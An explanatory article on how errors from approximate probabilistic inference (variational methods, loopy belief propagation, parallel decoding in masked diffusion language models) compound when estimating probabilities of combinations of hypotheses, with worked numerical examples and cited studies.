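# How Approximate Inference Errors Compound in AI Beliefs over Combinations of Hypotheses

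## What does it mean to hold beliefs over combinations, and why must they be approximated?

Approximate inference estimates probabilities that would take too long to compute exactly. AI systems need it whenever they reason about many uncertain things at once, because the number of possible combinations soon exceeds what any computer can list. Every approximation brings some error, and small errors on the parts of a problem can become large when a system combines them. The danger is greatest for questions about combinations, such as whether several safeguards will fail at the same time, where the correct probability may be very small and a decision may depend on it.

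Diagnosis is the usual textbook case. A machine with n components, each either sound or faulty, has 2^n possible states. *What is an Optimal Diagnosis?* (Poole and Provan, 2013) works through a circuit with four gates, a, b, c and d, which should stay open but can short. Current flows if a has shorted, or if b has shorted along with c or d. The gates fail independently, with probabilities of 0.016, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.1. An engineer sees current flowing and wants to know which gates have failed.

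Four gates give 16 combinations, and the full list of their probabilities is the joint distribution. This list is called the prior before the observation and the posterior after it. Five combinations cannot carry current, so their posterior probability is zero. The most probable of the other eleven, at 0.34, is that b and c have shorted while a and d have not. Every other probability can be calculated by adding up entries in this list. The combinations in which b has shorted add up to 0.632, which is the marginal probability of that fault, meaning its probability regardless of the state of the other gates. The marginals for a, c and d are 0.409, 0.439 and 0.292. The combinations in which b and c have both shorted add up to 0.383, the probability of the conjunction. Dividing that by the marginal for c gives the conditional probability that b has shorted if c has, which is 0.87.

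The four marginals do not determine the joint distribution. Multiplying the marginals gives a 0.26 probability that a and b have both shorted, while the full list gives 0.04. Neither gate influences the other, but observing the current makes their faults dependent. The current needs only one explanation, so evidence that b caused it makes a short in a less likely. Whether this matters depends on what the diagnosis is for. Poole and Provan note that a repairer who can fix each gate separately needs only the marginals, but an operator who wants to know whether a component and its backup are both down needs the joint distribution.

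Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so about 60% of the faults to which a system gives a probability of 0.6 should turn out to be real. They are coherent when they are consistent with one another. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests for coherence with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that look fair by an agent's own probabilities but lose money whatever happens. For example, an agent that gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative would pay 1.1 for a pair of contracts that together return 1. Neither property guarantees the other. A program that starts from the wrong failure rates and then calculates perfectly is coherent but badly calibrated, and a forecaster who is well calibrated on single questions may still rate a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts.

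### Why exact answers are out of reach

Jaakkola and Jordan (2011), in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, a study from 1999, used a medical model with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, meaning symptoms and test results. A patient can have any set of diseases, so there are about 2^600 hypotheses, a number with 181 digits. The model treats the diseases as independent until findings arrive. They remain independent after a negative finding, because its probability is a product with one factor for each disease. The probability of a positive finding is one minus such a product, and multiplying out k of these differences produces up to 2^k terms. The best exact algorithms could handle roughly 20 positive findings. The difficult test cases had a median of 36 and a maximum of 61, and Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that exact answers would take an average of 50 years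 on the computers of the day. A computer twice as fast can handle only about one more positive finding.

Complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that any method can avoid the sum in general. The main results concern Bayesian networks, which store a joint distribution as a graph. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depends only on its parents in the graph, and the probability of a complete combination is the product of the matching table entries. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, as Huggins (2013) recounts in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. A fast algorithm for exact inference would therefore also yield fast algorithms for a huge family of search problems for which nobody has found one.

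The proof works by converting satisfiability into a network. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables makes a given formula true. In the network, a fair coin sets each variable, and each clause of the formula has a node that is true exactly when the coins satisfy that clause. An "and" joins the clause nodes to a final node, which is true only when every clause is satisfied. The probability that the final node is true equals the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n. An algorithm that computes this probability therefore solves satisfiability, because the formula can be satisfied exactly when the probability is above zero.

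It has also counted the solutions, since their number can be calculated from the probability. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, reduced Bayesian networks and several other forms of uncertain reasoning to this counting problem. Counting can be intractable even when finding a single solution is easy. Roth proved this for Horn formulas, a restricted kind of rule for which an algorithm can find a solution in time proportional to the formula's length. For most of the restricted kinds of formula he examined, even an approximate count is intractable.

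In 1993, Dagum and Luby asked whether approximation makes inference in Bayesian networks tractable. Huggins gives the two standards they used. If the true probability is p, an absolute approximation lies between p − ε and p + ε, and a relative approximation lies between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε). Meeting either standard is NP-hard, and even a fast randomized algorithm that usually succeeds cannot exist unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The relative case follows directly from the coin network. If the true probability is zero, the approximation must also be exactly zero, so the approximator would still solve the puzzle.

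The absolute case can be shown with a construction from Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, which adds a switch to the formula. When the switch is on, the permitted assignments are the m assignments that satisfy the formula. When it is off, exactly one assignment is permitted. Conditional on having a permitted assignment, with all of them equally likely, the probability that the switch is on is m/(m + 1). This is zero if the formula has no solution and at least one half otherwise, so an estimate with an error below one quarter is enough to tell whether a solution exists.

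Conditioning on evidence makes this case hard, and the same happens with modern generative models. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025) cites a 2024 construction by Gupta and colleagues in which sampling from the prior is easy, but sampling from the posterior after a noisy linear measurement is intractable under a cryptographic assumption.

Leland and Choi prove that it is NP-hard in general to find a replacement for the whole distribution that has easily computed marginals and is within a total variation distance of one quarter. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They also prove that a small distance places no limit on relative error. This seems to me the more troubling result for anyone interested in rare events, because a replacement within 0.01 of the truth may give a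 one-in-a-million event a probability close to 1%.

These are all worst-case results. They rule out a fast method that works on every network, but many particular networks are easy. In a tree with few parents per variable, an algorithm can pass partial sums along the branches without listing the combinations. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, give the general rule in terms of treewidth, which is roughly the size of the largest group of variables an algorithm must handle jointly. The running time is exponential in the treewidth but only linear in the size of the network. They also show that, under a standard hypothesis about the difficulty of satisfiability, no algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks can stay fast as treewidth grows. In the medical model, the corresponding group had a median size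 of about 150 variables, which makes general exact algorithms infeasible. The 50-year estimate is for an algorithm tailored to that model, and its running time is exponential in the number of positive findings rather than in the treewidth.

The probabilities in a network's tables, as well as its structure, can make a problem easy. Huggins describes a later algorithm by Dagum and Luby that gives relative approximations quickly, provided that no table entry changes by too large a ratio when the parents' values change. The puzzle networks violate this condition because their clause nodes are deterministic. *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single type of arithmetic circuit can represent the known easy models, from hidden Markov models to tree-shaped networks. It also shows that these are not the only easy models, because some functions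 with easy marginals have no compact circuit of that type, again under a standard assumption. Jaakkola and Jordan point out that engineers cannot solve most problems in fluid mechanics exactly, yet their approximate methods work well over large domains, and that the hardness theorems are no reason to expect inference to be different.

### Simple families and samples

One alternative to computing the full joint distribution is variational inference, which searches a simpler family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. The simplest family treats the variables as independent, so that 600 marginals replace 2^600 probabilities. This is called a factorized, or mean-field, approximation. Richer families keep some of the dependencies between variables but take more computation to fit. According to *Theory and computation for structured variational inference* (2025), the choice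 of family determines both the difficulty of the computation and the bias of the result.

The other way is to draw a limited number of combinations at random. If a program could draw 1,000 states of the four-gate circuit from the posterior, about 383 of them, give or take 15, would have b and c both shorted. The same draws could be used for any other question about the circuit. Programs can seldom draw directly from a posterior, so most methods either draw from an easier distribution and reweight the results, as in importance sampling, or take a long random walk that visits each combination in proportion to its probability.

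### Inference error and model error

A system's probability can be wrong because of inference error or model error. Inference error is the gap between the answer the system's model implies and the answer its approximate computation produces. Model error is the gap between what the model implies and how the world is, and it would remain even with unlimited computing power.

The game of Go shows inference error in isolation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic AI that estimates probabilities, notes that the rules of Go are known perfectly and fit on a page of code, but optimal play is computationally infeasible. Any mistake in a Go program's estimate of who will win, given best play, is therefore a mistake of computation. The paper calls this kind of doubt "computational uncertainty" because more computation reduces it, without more data from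 the world.

The circuit example would contain model error if b and c shared a cooling fan and so tended to fail together, because the model assumes independent failures. Its figure of 0.383 for the pair would then be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. More data may not fix this. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) describes what usually happens when the truth lies outside the model. The posterior concentrates around a "pseudo-true" parameter, the best setting available within the wrong model, and the system becomes confident in it.

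In practice the two kinds of error can overlap, because an inference error can change which model a system believes. *Superintelligent Agents* considers a system that uses approximate inference to judge how well each theory fits the data. A detailed theory whose predictions take a lot of computation will tend to get too low a score, so the system will favour theories that are easier to compute, much as chemists use approximations when the quantum equations are too hard to solve. I expect this effect to be hard to spot from outside, since an observer sees only the final probability.

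### How small errors add up

The most common measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same combinations x,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)].

*Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013) describes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q), as the loss from using Q when P is the true distribution. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. The divergence is zero only if P and Q agree, and it depends on their order. Suppose P gives a fault a probability of 0.5 and Q gives it 0.01. Then D(P‖Q) is 1.61 nats and D(Q‖P) is 0.64 nats. If Q gives the fault a probability of zero, D(P‖Q) becomes infinite, while D(Q‖P) rises to 0.69 nats.

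If P is the true distribution and Q the approximation, the forward order D(P‖Q) penalizes Q for assigning too little probability to real possibilities, while the reverse order D(Q‖P) penalizes it for assigning too much to unreal ones. Filbry and colleagues score language models with the forward order because they consider it worse, in scientific work, to discard a viable hypothesis too early than to be slow to drop one that is no longer viable.

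KL divergence adds up over independent parts. If P and Q are both products over N parts, the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x) is a sum of N logarithms, one for each part, and its average under P is the sum of the separate divergences:

D(P‖Q) = D(P₁‖Q₁) + D(P₂‖Q₂) + … + D(P_N‖Q_N).

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, give a binomial example in which the divergence over N trials is exactly N times that of a single trial. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a model gives heads a probability of 50%, one toss contributes 0.02 nats. A hundred tosses contribute 2 nats, so the true distribution typically gives the observed sequence about seven times the probability that the model does. With a thousand tosses, the ratio typically exceeds 500 million.

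The same arithmetic applies to a single reported number. Suppose a system computes the probability of a conjunction by multiplying 100 factors, each with a relative error of 1%. If every factor is too high, the product is too high by a factor of 1.01^100, or about 2.7. If every factor is too low, the product is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, times the correct value. If 50 factors are too high and 50 too low, the product is off by only half a percent, and if the signs are random, the typical error is around 10%. Whether the errors share a direction, as they may well do if they share a cause, therefore matters more than their individual size. With 1,000 factors, the product is too high by a factor of about 21,000 if every factor is too high, but the typical error is only about 37% if the signs are random.

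Errors can compound this way across variables, time steps and chained answers. The previous example showed compounding across variables, where one probability is built from many factors at a single moment.

Approximation errors can compound across time steps in systems that track a changing situation. Such a system keeps a belief state, a probability distribution over the present state given all observations so far, and updates it at every step. Boyen and Koller show a small network whose variables start out independent and have only a few connections, yet all become correlated by the third time step. A tracker that stores a separate belief for each variable has to approximate again at every step, starting from the result of its previous approximation.

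Errors can compound across chained answers when a system uses its own answers as inputs to further questions. A language model might estimate the chance of a first event, then of a second event given the first, and so on through a long scenario, and multiply the results. It might also treat an early answer as settled and reason from there. If that answer is false, every later probability is conditional on something that did not happen, so the error can be larger than a few percent per link.

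## How do factorized approximations distort probabilities?

A factorized approximation leaves out the dependencies between variables by design. It can also get the probabilities of individual variables wrong, depending on how it is chosen.

Variational inference approximates the true posterior P in three steps. A designer first picks a family of distributions, such as the factorized family, and next picks a divergence to measure the gap between P and a member Q of that family. An optimizer then adjusts the probabilities in Q until the divergence stops falling.

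Most variational inference uses the reverse order of the divergence, D(Q‖P), because it is easier to compute than the forward order, D(P‖Q). The forward order is an average over P, which is the distribution the program cannot compute. The reverse order is an average over Q and requires P only up to a constant factor. The program can usually find the joint probability of one complete combination and the evidence by multiplying table entries. Getting P from this would mean dividing by the total probability of the evidence, which is hard to compute, but that division changes D(Q‖P) by the same amount for every Q, so the optimizer can skip it. The forward order is practical mainly when a program has samples from P, as it does when it learns from data.

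### The least error a product can have

The forward order has a simple solution. If Q is a product with factors Q₁ to Q_N, and P has marginals P₁ to P_N, then

D(P‖Q) = D(P‖P₁P₂…P_N) + D(P₁‖Q₁) + … + D(P_N‖Q_N).

This follows from writing P/Q as P/(P₁P₂…P_N) times the ratios P₁/Q₁ to P_N/Q_N, taking logarithms and averaging under P. The first term does not depend on Q. The other terms are never negative, and they are all zero when Q has the true marginals. The product of the true marginals therefore has the smallest forward error of any product distribution. That error is the first term, the total correlation of P. It equals the sum of the entropies of the single variables minus the entropy of the joint distribution, where entropy is the average value of −ln P.

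If two bits must agree, and 00 and 11 each have a probability of one half, then each bit alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The product distribution that minimizes the forward KL divergence gives all four combinations a probability of one quarter, which puts half of its probability on the impossible states 01 and 10. The total correlation is one bit, or 0.69 nats.

The error grows with the number of variables. If ten binary variables must all agree, and all 0s and all 1s are equally likely, their total correlation is nine bits. The product of their marginals gives "all ten are 1" a probability of 1 in 1,024, when the correct probability is one half. The same problem arises in language models that write several words at once and in trackers that store a separate belief for each variable.

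In the four-gate circuit, the total correlation is 1.0 nat after the engineer sees current flowing. The product of the four correct marginals assigns 37% probability to states in which no current could flow.

### What the reverse order does instead

Minimizing the divergence in the reverse order, D(Q‖P), gives a very different answer for the two agreeing bits. D(Q‖P) is infinite if Q gives any probability to 01 or 10, and a product distribution can avoid both states only by fixing both bits to the same value. The best Q therefore assigns probability 1 to either 00 or 11. Both choices have a divergence of 0.69 nats, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

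The circuit has several such solutions. A product can exclude every state without current by making it certain that a has shorted, that b and c have both shorted, or that b and d have both shorted. Making it certain that a has shorted gives the lowest divergence, 0.89 nats. The other gates then return to their prior probabilities, so the program reports a 0.1 probability that b has shorted, when the exact posterior is 0.632. Making it certain that b and c have shorted gives 0.96 nats, only slightly worse. An optimizer that reaches this solution cannot leave it by small steps, because any small step away from certainty makes the divergence infinite. The program would then report a 0.016 probability that a has shorted, when the exact posterior is 0.409. So two engineers who start the same program from different points could replace different gates.

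The effect also occurs without the impossible states that make these examples extreme. Suppose two bits agree with probability r, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If r is below about 0.88, the best product in the reverse order correctly gives each bit a probability of one half. Above that value there are two equally good solutions, one favouring 0 for both bits and the other favouring 1. At r = 0.95, the second solution gives each bit a 0.92 probability of being 1, which implies a 0.85 probability that both are 1. The true probability is 0.475. A small change in the strength of a dependency can turn accurate marginals into badly overconfident ones.

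### Three measures of uncertainty, at most one of them right

With continuous variables, the distortion depends on how one measures uncertainty. Suppose two quantities are jointly Gaussian, with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The marginal variance is the variance of one quantity when the other is unknown. The marginal precision is a diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix, and for a Gaussian it equals one divided by the quantity's variance when the other is known. The generalized variance is the determinant of the covariance matrix, which describes the spread of the whole distribution and, for a Gaussian, determines the entropy.

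The generalized variance here is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, and each marginal precision is 1/0.19, or 5.26. A factorized Gaussian can match any one of the three measures:

| Distribution | Variance of each quantity | Precision of each quantity | Generalized variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 5.26 | 0.19 |
| Factorized, precisions matched | 0.19 | 5.26 | 0.036 |
| Factorized, generalized variance matched | 0.44 | 2.29 | 0.19 |
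| Factorized, variances matched | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Minimizing the reverse KL divergence matches the exact distribution's precisions, while minimizing the forward KL divergence matches its variances. The resulting probabilities differ greatly for rare events. The exact probability that the first quantity exceeds 2 is about 1 in 44, but the reverse KL approximation, which has a variance of 0.19, gives about 1 in 450,000. The exact probability that both quantities exceed 2 is about 1.3%. The forward KL approximation gives 0.05%, which is 26 times too low, and the reverse KL approximation gives about 5 in a trillion.

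Factorized approximations can also overestimate probabilities. The product with the correct variances gives a 0.05% probability that the first quantity is above 2 while the second is below −2, but the exact probability is far below one in a trillion.

Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024) prove in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* that if a distribution P has any correlations, a factorized approximation Q can match at most one of three measures of P's uncertainty: the marginal variances, the marginal precisions or the generalized variance. The theorem applies to any P with a finite, invertible covariance matrix, Gaussian or not, and to any method of choosing Q, so a better optimizer cannot remove the conflict between the measures.

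The main step of the proof compares determinants. The generalized variance of P is the product of its marginal variances times the determinant of its correlation matrix. By Hadamard's inequality, that determinant is below 1 whenever the variables are correlated. The generalized variance of Q is the product of its variances alone, so it is too large if those variances match P's. The same argument applied to the inverse covariance matrix shows that Q's generalized variance is too small if its precisions match P's.

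The conflict between variances and precisions follows from the law of total variance, which splits a quantity's variance into the part that remains once the others are known and the part that the others explain. In the example, these parts are 0.19 and 0.81, which add up to the full variance of 1. An approximation with the correct precisions keeps only the 0.19.

Margossian and colleagues also rank divergences by the variances they produce when P and Q are both Gaussian. Their ordering, from the smallest variances to the largest, is:

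- the reverse score-based divergence, which compares the slopes of the two log densities, averaged over Q
- the reverse KL divergence
- the Rényi divergences, a family with a parameter α between 0 and 1 that runs from the reverse KL to the forward KL
- the forward KL divergence
- the forward score-based divergence, which averages over P.

With a correlation of 0.9, the factorized approximation's variances are 0.10 for the reverse score-based divergence, 0.19 for the reverse KL, 0.44 for the Rényi divergence with α = 0.5, 1 for the forward KL and 1.81 for the forward score-based divergence. For any Gaussian P, exactly one value of α gives the correct entropy, but that value depends on the number of variables and their correlations, so a user cannot set it in advance. With three or more variables, the score-based divergences can also give zero or infinite variances.

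### Does variational inference always understate uncertainty?

People often say that variational inference understates uncertainty. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) proves this for a factorized Gaussian Q fitted to a Gaussian P by minimizing the reverse KL divergence. None of Q's variances is larger than the corresponding variance in P. If any variables in P are correlated, at least one of Q's variances is too small, and so is its entropy.

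Even then, the size of the shortfall depends on the measure. Margossian and Saul consider n equally correlated variables. As n grows, the entropy shortfall per variable goes to zero, while each variance shrinks towards a fixed fraction of its true value. With 64 variables and a correlation of 0.9, each variance is about a tenth of what it should be, but the entropy is only 0.04 nats per variable too low. Smaller variances reduce the entropy of Q, but ignoring the correlations increases it. Here the two effects nearly cancel, so someone who checked only the entropy would miss the large error in the variances.

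Outside this setting, factorized approximations don't always understate uncertainty. Minimizing the forward KL divergence gives the correct variances but overstates the entropy, and minimizing the forward score-based divergence overstates both. The reverse KL divergence can also lead to overstated uncertainty when the variables are discrete. If two fair bits agree 85% of the time, minimizing it gives the uniform product, whose entropy is 2 bits instead of the true 1.61.

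The evidence from realistic models is mixed. In Margossian and Saul's experiments with non-Gaussian models, the reverse KL divergence understated the variances on average, but not for every variable. Margossian and colleagues later tested their ordering of the divergences on five non-Gaussian targets. The ordering by variance held in only two, a curved two-variable distribution and a credit-scoring model. The ordering by entropy held in all five, but they could not reliably compute the true entropies, so they could not say which divergence came closest to them.

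### Counting the same evidence twice

Belief propagation, an algorithm that Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, makes a different independence assumption. It works on a graph that links variables that directly affect one another. Each variable repeatedly sends each neighbour a message summarizing the evidence it has received from everywhere else, so the neighbour does not get its own evidence straight back. The algorithm calculates the belief about a variable by multiplying its local evidence by all its incoming messages, which assumes that the messages carry separate evidence. This assumption holds in a graph without loops, so the beliefs there are exact.

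If a graph has loops, belief propagation can count the same evidence more than once. Suppose A, B and C are binary variables joined in a triangle, and each link favours agreement by nine to one. The only evidence is about A, and it favours the value 1 by seven to three, so the exact probability that A is 1 is 0.70. Belief propagation passes this evidence from A to B, then to C and back to A, where it counts as new support. The same happens in the opposite direction, and the estimated probability that A is 1 settles at 0.90.

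Weiss (1997), in *Belief Propagation and Revision in Networks with Loops*, explains this by "unwrapping" the loop into a long chain that contains many copies of each variable and its evidence. Belief propagation gives the exact answer for the chain, which is a different problem from the original. For a single loop of binary variables, he derives the relation between the true probability p and the loopy belief b:

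p = [λ₁b + λ₂(1 − b)] / (λ₁ + λ₂).

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the larger and smaller eigenvalues of the matrix formed by multiplying the link tables and local evidence around the loop. In the triangle they are 0.566 and 0.190, and correcting a belief of 0.90 gives 0.70. The ratio of the eigenvalues also determines how quickly the messages converge, so the error is small when convergence is fast. A program can measure this ratio from the convergence rate and use it to correct the beliefs exactly.

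According to the formula, double counting can also cause underconfidence. If λ₂ is negative, as it is when all three links in the triangle favour disagreement, the beliefs are too close to one half. Whatever the sign of λ₂, beliefs about variables on the loop always fall on the correct side of one half. Beliefs about variables attached to the loop from outside may not, because the algorithm counts evidence from the loop more often than evidence from elsewhere.

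*Correctness of belief propagation in Gaussian graphical models of arbitrary topology* (Weiss and Freeman, 1999) proves that if belief propagation converges on a Gaussian model, the means are correct however many loops the graph has, but the variances are generally wrong. The means can therefore serve as best estimates, but the probabilities of extreme values are unreliable because they depend on the variances.

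Loops can also make beliefs incoherent. Belief propagation gives a joint table for each linked pair of variables, and after convergence these tables agree about the single variables, but there may be no joint distribution that fits them all. For example, suppose A, B and C are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One table could make A and B always differ, another B and C, and another A and C, but three bits cannot all differ from one another. Wainwright (2006), in *Inconsistent parameter estimation in Markov random fields*, calls such locally consistent numbers pseudomarginals.

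In the 1999 study *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (2013) tested the algorithm on four kinds of network with many loops. Two were synthetic, one was ALARM, a network for monitoring patients in intensive care, and one was the medical network with 600 diseases. On the synthetic networks and ALARM, the algorithm always converged, typically within about 15 rounds of messages, and its beliefs were close to the exact marginals.

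Murphy and colleagues tested the algorithm on the medical network using the four patient cases with few enough positive findings for exact calculation. It failed to converge on any of them. The beliefs about nearly every disease alternated between two quite different values, and the exact answer often, but not always, lay between them.

One cause seems to be the low prior probabilities of the diseases, typically around 1 in 1,000. When Murphy and colleagues replaced these priors with random values between 0 and 1, all four cases converged to accurate answers. Low priors also produced oscillation in a small synthetic version of the network, and weak links between diseases and findings had a similar effect. Evidence untypical of the model, which they had also suspected, could not be the whole explanation, because the other synthetic network still converged when tested with such evidence. Four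 cases from one network are limited evidence, but they suggest that the method may be unreliable for diagnosing rare faults.

Averaging the two values that a belief oscillated between gave very poor results. Blending each message with the previous one made oscillation less common, but several of the resulting beliefs were quite inaccurate. Bad answers were also harder to recognize without the oscillation, which had been a sign that something was wrong. Researchers are still looking for better corrections, and *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (2024) presents one for graphs with loops.

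### Can errors in training and inference cancel?

In practice, a program often learns its model from data with the same approximation that it later uses to answer questions. Wainwright shows that the errors from learning and inference can then partly cancel. He considers a program that learns a network from samples and uses it to recover hidden values from noisy observations. The learned model is wrong even with unlimited data, but it can give better predictions than the true model, because the program would have to approximate those predictions too.

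The cancellation works because training adjusts the model until its approximate marginals match the frequencies in the data. If a new observation is pure noise, the program uses those marginals, which are exactly right. If the observation is nearly perfect, the program hardly needs the model. Wainwright proves a bound on the extra error for observations between these extremes. His proof requires the approximation to be stable, so that small changes in its inputs cause only small changes in its answers.

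Ordinary belief propagation can be unstable. On a grid of 64 variables, Wainwright compared it with a reweighted version that reduces the influence of each link, and with a model that treated the variables as independent. When the links were weak, both forms of belief propagation had mean squared errors within 1% of the best possible. With strong links, the error of ordinary belief propagation was up to 50% above the best possible and sometimes higher than the independent model's, while the reweighted version remained accurate.

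The triangle shows how the cancellation can fail. If ordinary belief propagation learns the link strengths from unlimited data, it gives the correct marginals and pair probabilities when there is no evidence. But after the seven-to-three clue about A, it gives 0.99, when the correct answer is 0.70. With the true link strengths it gave 0.90, so matching training to inference made the error worse. The reweighted version, trained on the same data, gives just under 0.70.

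Even where the cancellation works, Wainwright's bound covers only the average squared error over single variables, not the error in the probability of a combination. The learned parameters are also tuned to one approximation, so replacing it with exact inference can make the answers worse. Westling and McCormick (2019) point out in *Beyond prediction* that, depending on the model and the approximation, parameters fitted by variational inference may not approach their true values as the data grow. This is a problem for scientists who want to interpret the parameters, because they can check predictions against held-out data but have no equally direct way to check a parameter.

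### What richer families recover

A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix exactly reproduces the example with a correlation of 0.9, so all three measures of uncertainty are correct. It requires n(n + 1)/2 covariance entries instead of n variances, or 180,300 instead of 600 for a problem with 600 variables.

A designer can divide discrete variables into small groups, keep a joint probability table for each group, and treat the groups as independent. In the circuit, a joint table for a and b needs three numbers instead of two. It reduces the minimum forward error from 1.0 to 0.47 nats, and the probability assigned to states without current from 37% to 23%. Larger groups reduce the error further, but a table for k binary variables needs 2^k − 1 numbers.

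A tree of links between pairs often needs fewer numbers. Each link reduces the least forward error by the total correlation of the pair it joins. A chain of nine links describes the ten agreeing bits exactly, using 19 numbers instead of 1,023. A tree is less helpful when the dependencies form loops, because it must leave some of them out. Adding them back increases the treewidth, and with it the computation needed for exact calculation within the family.

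A richer family of approximations may still not contain the true posterior. Margossian and colleagues note that a symmetric approximation to a lopsided target may match the target's peak or its mean, but not both. They expect further impossibility theorems for richer families. They also cite an argument, from work on problems with many variables, that it is easier to improve results by enlarging the family and keeping the reverse KL divergence than by switching to certain other divergences.

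## What goes wrong when a language model writes several words at once?

Most language models write one word at a time. A masked diffusion language model can write several at once, but it does so with a factorized approximation, drawing each word from its own marginal distribution as if the words were independent.

The model starts from a row of blanks, called masks. At each step, a neural network reads the whole row, including any words already in place, and outputs a probability distribution for every blank. The program picks some of the blanks and fills each with a word drawn from its own distribution. It repeats this with the updated row until no blanks remain. In practice, the model uses tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

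A word-by-word model can represent any joint distribution over a text, because of the chain rule:

P(x₁, …, x_n) = P(x₁) P(x₂ | x₁) … P(x_n | x₁, …, x_{n−1}).

Each factor depends on all the words before it, so the product keeps every dependency, but the network must run once per word. The same is true of masked diffusion when it fills one blank per step. Filling several blanks correctly in a single step would require their joint distribution, which has too many combinations to list.

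*Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* (Wu and Cai, 2026) separates two errors in the output. Estimation error is a form of model error that arises because the network learned its marginals from limited data. Parallelization error is an inference error that arises from drawing words independently when they depend on each other, and it remains even if every marginal is exactly right.

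### Two sentences, eight combinations

*Domino* (Ahmed, Chebbah and colleagues, 2026) illustrates parallelization error with three blanks that should read either "A dog barks" or "Two dogs bark", each with probability 1/2. The correct marginal at each blank gives each of the two possible words a probability of 1/2. Drawing the three words independently therefore produces eight combinations, each with probability 1/8. Six of them, such as "A dogs bark", match neither sentence, so three quarters of the outputs are wrong.

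The total correlation is 3 ln 2 − ln 2 = 2 ln 2, which is 1.39 nats or 2 bits. When all valid outputs are equally likely, and independent sampling also produces each of them with equal probability, a total correlation of C bits means that an independent sample is valid with probability 2^−C, which is one quarter here.

### How the loss adds up over steps

The program can avoid the whole error in this example with two steps. If it first writes "A", the network's next run gives "dog" and "barks" probabilities of 1, and it can safely write both together. What matters at each step is the conditional total correlation, meaning the total correlation of the new words given the words already in place. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the ParallelBench*, prove that with exact marginals the forward KL divergence of the finished text is the sum of these losses, each averaged over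 the possible earlier words:

D(P‖Q) = E[TC(S₁)] + E[TC(S₂ | S₁)] + … + E[TC(S_T | S₁, …, S_{T−1})].

S₁ to S_T are the groups of words that the program writes at steps 1 to T. With the best choice of groups, the loss never rises as the number of steps grows, and it is zero when the program writes one word per step. With a poor choice, the loss can be higher even with more steps. For example, suppose there are two separate pairs of bits, and the bits in each pair always agree. Writing one bit from each pair at each step takes two steps and loses nothing, but a three-step schedule that begins with both bits of one pair loses one bit.

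Kang and colleagues calculate the loss for operations on a list of n names, treating each name as a single token. Copying the list has zero loss because the input fixes every name in the output. Shuffling it in a single step has a loss of n log₂ n − log₂ n! bits, because each name can appear in only one place. For ten names this is 11.4 bits, so 1 attempt in 2,756 gives a valid shuffle. Writing two names per step raises the success rate to about 25%, but the rate still falls towards zero as the list gets longer.

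Marginal probabilities can mislead about a joint event, as when a model must replace exactly one name, chosen at random, in a list of 20. Each name has a 95% chance of staying. If the model draws each name independently, it replaces exactly one name 38% of the time, none 36% of the time and more than one 26% of the time. A program that always picks the most probable word, or one that writes every word with a confidence above 90%, would fail every time because it would keep all 20 names.

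### Modest forward divergence, many impossible outputs

In *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolated parallelization error using an artificial process whose probabilities they could calculate exactly. The process generates 64 bits in eight blocks of eight. Seven bits in each block are content, and the eighth is a parity bit that records whether the number of 1s among those seven is odd. Each content bit is 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1, depending on a hidden setting that usually stays the same from one block to the next. The parity bit is wrong with a small probability, called the noise, which Zhang and colleagues varied from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million.

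The sampler drew all eight bits of a block at once from the exact marginals, given the earlier blocks. At the lowest noise level, close to half the blocks were incoherent, meaning the true process would almost never produce them. The reverse KL divergence exceeded 70 nats. The forward divergence was only 11 to 13 nats and hardly changed with the noise level.

The forward divergence is an average over true outputs, which nearly always obey the parity rule. Independent draws give a block that obeys the rule about half the probability it should have, which adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per block and about 5.5 nats over eight blocks. Most of the remaining divergence comes from the content bits, which depend on one another through the hidden setting. The reverse divergence is an average over the sampler's own outputs. At the lowest noise, each block that breaks the rule adds about 18 nats, the natural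 logarithm of 100 million. An output has four such blocks on average, which together add about 74 nats. At the highest noise, these blocks would add half as much, even though the sampler breaks the rule just as often.

A model with a modest forward divergence can therefore still have a high failure rate. If each block has an even chance of obeying the rule, all eight blocks obey it in only about 1 output in 256.

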